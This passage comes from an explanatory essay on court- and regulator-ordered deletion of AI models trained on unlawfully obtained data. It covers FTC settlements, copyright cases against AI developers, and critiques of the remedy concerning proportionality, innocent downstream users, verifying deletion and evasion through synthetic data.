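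Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the material, according to a document seen by Reuters and described in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with third parties. The certification suggests that the FTC had taken an interest in the deletion and may have asked for it without ordering it. The settlement gave the FTC no deletion clause to enforce against Clarifai if the company had kept a copy.

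OkCupid could not have deleted Clarifai's models itself because it did not own them, which may be why the settlement had no deletion clause. But the FTC could have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete them, as Rite Aid had to ask third parties, or could have pursued Clarifai separately. Trahan called Clarifai's confirmation "a step in the right direction" and said the FTC should never have settled for less. Together with Meador's remark, the case suggests that the agency had become more reluctant to demand deletion, though one settlement is weak evidence of a policy.

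### Copyright law and generative AI

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503) expressly authorizes courts to order destruction. A court can impound disputed items during a case and has discretion in its final judgment to order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies that the defendant made or used in violation of the owner's rights. The same power covers articles that can be used to reproduce such copies, such as printing plates, moulds and film negatives.

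A model might count as an infringing copy if it has memorised a work. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. If a user types the first line of a newspaper article and a chatbot produces the remaining 800 words exactly, the model's parameters must contain the text in some form. This theory depends on recovering the work, so it would not cover a model that had learned only general facts about language from the article.

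Under the other theory, the model is more like a printing plate. The copyright owner does not have to show that the parameters themselves are a copy, only that the model is a means of making infringing copies. But unlike a plate, which prints one work, a language model can produce an enormous range of lawful text. Read literally, the provision might also cover a photocopier used to copy a novel. A judge worried about such a broad reading could choose another "reasonable disposition", such as requiring the developer to block the infringing output.

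The New York Times invoked this provision when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. It attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles nearly word for word, which would support either theory. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used misleading prompts to get these results and that training on the articles was fair use. The case was still pending at the end of 2025.

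Fair use can defeat a destruction claim before the court reaches either theory. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a suit by authors against Anthropic that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies of their books. Under that ruling, only the library files were unlawful, so the judge had no infringing model to destroy.

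Anthropic's settlement with the authors likewise did not require the company to delete or retrain a model. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries and the copies made from them. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. If the company had trained any model on those files, their algorithmic shadow would remain in it.

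Two European rulings from November 2025 depended heavily on whether a model had memorised its training data. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs on which Stability had trained it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which represents German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made the models produce those lyrics. The court granted an injunction and held OpenAI liable for damages, but did not order the company to delete its models. The two courts applied different national laws to different evidence, and neither interpreted Section 503. By the end of 2025 no American court had ordered a developer to destroy a generative model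 for infringing copyright.

### What Li has said about generative AI

Li published "Algorithmic Destruction" before these suits began, so the paper does not apply her proposal to them. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* interviewed her about CommonPool, a huge public collection of images and captions scraped from the web, in which researchers had found passports and credit cards. Li said the law is unclear about what a right to deletion means for someone whose data is in a training set. She said that if an organisation deletes the data but does not delete or retrain the model, the harm will still be done.

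That summarizes her article's argument, except that she named retraining as an alternative to deletion. She was also discussing privacy, whereas The New York Times wants models destroyed because it owns the articles. Because she criticizes heavy reliance on copyright, her support for deletion as a privacy remedy should not be taken as support for the newspaper's request.

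## What are the main objections, and how strong are they?

According to Li's July 2026 CV, Daniel Solove and Paul Schwartz excerpt the article in their casebook *Information Privacy Law*, and Lawrence Solum featured it on his Legal Theory blog. Li also writes there that technology companies and government agencies, including intelligence agencies, have shared the article internally, but outsiders can't check this.

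Even critics of model deletion accept much of Li's account of the problem. Wilf-Townsend uses her term "algorithmic shadow" to explain why an order to delete only the data may leave people exposed. He also agrees that a company that keeps its model may keep most of what it gained by breaking the law, but he objects to how much model deletion orders destroy.

Hutson and Winters turned their conference draft into one of the main defences of the remedy, published in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* in 2024. In passages that Wilf-Townsend quotes, they argue that deletion discourages "wanton data extractionism" and reduces technology companies' advantage over law enforcement in information and power. They also expect it to make companies more accountable for their datasets, since a company that might lose a model has a reason to record where its data came from. Wilf-Townsend adds that a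 regulator ordering deletion does not have to work out how large a fine would deter a very profitable company. Li similarly expects the individual right to make companies more careful, although it would also burden them.

Few critics have challenged Li's own text. Belkadi and Jasserand objected that she relied on no experiments, but most of the later criticism concerns the remedy as the FTC has written it into its orders. Li anticipated some of that criticism, conceding that deletion "could harm smaller companies and potentially chill innovation".

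### Destroying a whole model over a little data

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful record is enough to require a model's deletion. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and 0.1% of its data was unlawful. That data's pro-rata share of the cost is $100,000, but deletion wipes out the full $100 million investment, a thousand times as much.

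The gap can be far wider for large language models. Wilf-Townsend estimates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The works' proportional share of a $100 million model trained on that much text would be about nine dollars. He also gives the example of a 500-word blog post, whose share would be half a cent.

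Wilf-Townsend worries that this would discourage companies from building useful models, and that it would distort lawsuits. If the blogger had a 1% chance of getting the $100 million model deleted, the company would have reason to pay up to $1 million to settle, however little the post had contributed or the blogger had suffered. This part of the objection applies especially to Li's individual right, because private claimants have no reason to use such a power sparingly, as an agency might.

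He also points out that ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, so the FTC's analogy to it does not support destroying a model that gained almost nothing from the unlawful data. But he thinks the early orders were plausibly proportionate. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised models that seem to have got most of their value from data the companies obtained by deception.

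Under his proposed test, the judge first estimates roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the judge should ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, whether deletion would hurt the company and the public much more than keeping the model would hurt the victim, and whether a filter, further training or machine unlearning could prevent the harm at less cost.

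Wilf-Townsend compares the second situation to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and make its owner pay for the land, provided the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know it crossed the boundary. A developer who unknowingly bought a dataset with a few unlawful records could argue for similar treatment. The argument would be weaker if the model kept revealing someone's private information and no filter could stop it. A judge might then order deletion even though that person's data added almost nothing to the model's value.

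Estimating that value is harder than counting records because the result depends on the method. Suppose a lawful and an unlawful dataset overlap, so that a model trained on either one alone would be worth $60 million and a model trained on both would be worth $100 million. Removing the unlawful dataset would reduce the value by $40 million, but that dataset alone would produce a model worth $60 million. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the datasets could be added, which gives $50 million here. The unlawful data therefore accounts for 40, 50 or 60% of the value, and a judge would have to choose a method to decide whether it accounts for most of it.

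Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, objects that such disputes could undo one of the main benefits of deletion, which is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do, since no expert is needed to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's model depended on the Facebook data. He acknowledges harder cases, such as a general model that a company has adapted with a small but valuable set of unlawful records.

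Many small claims pose another difficulty. If a company unlawfully took all of a model's data from a thousand people, 0.1% from each, anyone who sued alone would fail the value test. Wilf-Townsend suggests that they sue together. An agency can avoid the problem by bringing one case about the whole dataset, which is a good reason to prefer Li's enforcement tool to her individual right.

### Would a proportionate penalty deter anyone?

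The best reply to Wilf-Townsend is that a penalty proportional to the data's share of the dataset may be too small to stop companies from taking it. In "Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training" (2026), Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues argue that a company's real gain from unlawful data is the expense it avoided by not licensing or collecting the data properly. They also note that a model's performance depends heavily on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism, which may cost far more than its share of the dataset suggests.

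A company that cares only about money will break the law if the saving G exceeds the chance of being caught, p, times the penalty, F:

G > p × F

Suppose a licence for the 0.1% of data in the earlier example would have cost $500,000, and the company has a one in five chance of being caught. The expected cost of the $100,000 pro-rata penalty is then only $20,000. Even if regulators caught every offender, the company would still save $400,000 by taking the data. To remove the incentive, the penalty would have to be at least G ÷ p, or $2.5 million.

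A pro-rata penalty can therefore be much too low, but it doesn't follow that deletion is the right penalty. Deletion would cost $100 million, 40 times what deterrence requires. Wilf-Townsend accepts that penalties should sometimes exceed the harm to make up for offenders who escape punishment, as long as the penalties bear some relation to the harm. A $2.5 million fine would meet that condition.

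But the FTC often cannot impose such a fine for a first violation. Kaminski observes that the agency used deletion more after it lost monetary remedies in the Supreme Court in 2021, and suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement. If the choice is between an order that costs too much and one that costs almost nothing, the first may be better. But this argument for deletion depends on current American law, and would be much weaker if Congress let the agency impose adequate fines.

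Utsunomiya and colleagues also rely on the "head start" doctrine from trade secret law, under which a court can take away the lead a company gained by cheating. If unlawful data brought a product to market six months early, deleting the data afterwards does not undo that lead. Deleting the model may not either, if the company has already replaced it. A six-month ban on selling the product would match the advantage more closely. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the Everalbum order as precedent for extending the remedy to the model itself, but that order was a settlement, which is weak support for imposing deletion on a company that objects.

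They prefer rolling a model back over having it unlearn data. Developers would save copies frequently during training, and if a dataset later proved unlawful, they would resume training with clean data from the last copy made before they used it. This could save a lot of money if the dataset was introduced near the end of training. But if a thousand unlawful records were scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first would appear on average about 0.1% of the way in, and the developer would have to repeat nearly all of the training.

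Li concedes that deletion can deter too much innovation, but her definition of algorithmic destruction sets no minimum for how much of the data must be "misbegotten". If the proportionality objection succeeds, most of her enforcement tool would remain, since regulators could still order the deletion of models built mainly on unlawful data, and sometimes of models whose developers knowingly broke the law. Her individual right would be much narrower. One person's data rarely accounts for much of a large model's value, so that person would usually have to show that the model was still harming them and that no milder remedy would help.

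### Hitting the wrong people

In "Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement", an article for the *UC Irvine Law Review*, the legal scholar Christina Lee of George Washington University asks whether deletion would fix what went wrong and who would bear the burden. As Kaminski explains in Jotwell, Lee thinks the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. Data-based deletion addresses how a company built a model and takes away the benefit of unlawful data. Use-based deletion addresses the harm a model does in use, and is closer to a product recall.

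The difference affects what a regulator has to prove. A car maker may have to recall a car with faulty brakes even if it broke no rule in designing them, because the test is whether the car is dangerous in normal use. Recalls also vary in severity, from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in production with refunds. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order AI systems to be recalled or withdrawn. If a model works badly for one group of people, a regulator following this approach might first require a warning or a correction, and demand the model's removal only if that failed.

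Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast episode, discuss several milder options, including injunctions, further training, unlearning, post-processing (adjusting a model's output without changing the model) and training-data attribution (estimating which examples influenced a given output). Attribution could help a regulator decide whether the unlawful data had caused the harm, but it would not repair anything by itself.

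Lee's other criticism is that many companies may contribute to a single AI product. Suppose a data broker sells unlawfully collected medical records to a developer, who trains a general-purpose model on them, and a hospital uses that model to build a tool that summarises doctors' notes. Deleting the model disables the hospital's tool, although the hospital did nothing wrong. The broker keeps the money from the sale. If the developer has already moved most of its customers to a newer model, it may not lose much either.

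A regulator could avoid some of this by also penalising the broker and giving the hospital time to switch. But harm to innocent users cannot always be a reason to spare the model, because a developer could then protect an unlawful model by signing up customers quickly. Wilf-Townsend raises a similar concern about models released to the public, since it seems unfair for a company to benefit from spreading the result of its own misconduct. According to Jotwell, Lee accepts that the recall version of deletion may be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks it often will not be.

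Lee's distinction exposes a problem in Li's proposal. Li's definition requires "misbegotten" data, so it covers only data-based deletion, but the harm from biased models that she emphasises comes from how companies use them. The definition would not cover the biased lending model from the earlier example if the lender had obtained its records lawfully, yet it would cover a harmless spelling checker trained on stolen data.

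Li's remark about smaller companies partly addresses the harm to businesses that build on other people's models, but not the case of a wrongdoer who loses little. If Lee is right, Li's proposal is strongest where the same company took the data, trained the model and profits from it, as Everalbum did. Addressing harmful uses would require a separate power to recall AI products, which could apply even if no one had obtained data unlawfully.

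### Checking that the model is gone

Deleting a model is a reliable remedy only if there is good assurance that no copy remains. A model with eight billion parameters, or weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a cheap memory stick. Wilf-Townsend notes that anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying to train it. The FTC's early orders relied mainly on a sworn statement from the company that it had destroyed the weights.

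Even an inspector with access to a company's computers would struggle to verify the company's claim that it had deleted a model. The inspector could search for files identical to the deleted one, but would miss a copy in which a single parameter had been changed. Comparing a suspected copy's answers with the old model's would work better, but only if someone had kept a record of the old model's answers. A record good enough to identify a hidden copy, however, may preserve some of the private information that the order was meant to remove.

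A destruction order cannot reach every copy of a model whose developer has published the weights, because other people can download and modify them. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. Other people hold millions of copies of it, and an American court generally cannot bind someone who was not a party to the case, so an order against Meta would not require them to delete anything.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes the same difficulty with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Control over them is divided among many parties, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He argues that stopping a system takes institutions as well as a switch, because someone needs the authority to order the stop and the evidence to justify it. He analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded independently by two language models, and found that nobody stopped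 the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.

Perez writes about halting running systems, which is easier to confirm than deletion. An inspector can see that a service is offline but cannot see whether a copy of a deleted file remains somewhere. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop depends. In a deletion case, similar access to storage records and training logs would at least give a regulator more evidence than the company's word.

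The objection that a company might secretly keep a copy of its model is weaker than it looks, because it applies just as much to orders to delete data, and few people would let a company keep stolen medical records for that reason. A company that hid a model would risk prosecution for perjury and would have to trust every employee who knew to keep quiet. It would also find it hard to sell the model openly as the same product. The concession Wilf-Townsend quotes from Li is about cost and innovation, so it does not address hidden copies. But her proposal would still work for models that a company runs on its own servers, provided regulators could inspect them. If the weights have been published, deletion could stop the developer from profiting, but it could not remove the algorithmic shadow from copies other people hold.

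### Passing the shadow on through synthetic data

A company can delete a model and still keep its benefit by first using it to produce synthetic data, artificial examples that resemble real ones, and training a new model on those. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn that synthetic data can let developers get around people's consent. Because the FTC's deletion orders have depended mainly on a lack of consent, Whitney and Norman think this would make deterrence and enforcement harder.

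The earlier four-salary example shows how the evasion works. The model stores an average of 60, which would be 50 without the disputed 90. The company uses the model to generate four typical salaries: 55, 58, 62 and 65. It then deletes the original records and model, and trains a new model on the generated salaries. Their average is also 60, so the new model retains the full shadow of 10 even though it never processed the 90.

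Using an old model to train a new one is practical, although with large models the transfer would usually be less perfect. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2021 face-analysis project in which researchers trained a model on synthetic images generated partly with models trained on real ones. He argues from this example that a company allowed to keep an old model could use it to build new ones. Deleting the old model prevents this only if the order comes before the company has generated the data it needs.

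The wording of some orders may already cover this evasion. The "work product" that Cambridge Analytica had to destroy could include synthetic records made from the Facebook data, and the FTC's 2024 order against X-Mode, a location data company, expressly covered "derived data". The evasion would still be hard to prove. An investigator looking at a folder of synthetic faces will find no real person who could complain, and may have no way to tell which photographs the generator was trained on. Requiring companies to record how they made their synthetic data would help, though a dishonest company could falsify the records. Whitney and Norman allow for synthetic data made from real data that people properly consented to share, so a ban on all synthetic data would go further than their argument requires.

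Li does not include this kind of evasion among the drawbacks she concedes, but her idea of the algorithmic shadow helps to answer it. It explains why a second model can carry on the wrong done in training the first, even though it never used the original records. Her remedy would therefore have to extend to later models and the synthetic data used to train them. If it covered only the first model, a company could comply in full and keep most of what it had gained.

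Extending the remedy this way makes the proportionality problem worse. Chatbot-written text is now all over the web, and developers collect it as training data. If a court found that one popular chatbot's training data was partly unlawful, many competitors' models would also contain a faint shadow of that data, even though their developers had taken nothing. A rule that required destroying every model with any trace of the data would reach all of them. To limit the remedy to a company that copied its own model on purpose, a court would have to consider how much of the new model's value came from the old one and whether the developer knew. Both questions are part of Wilf-Townsend's test.
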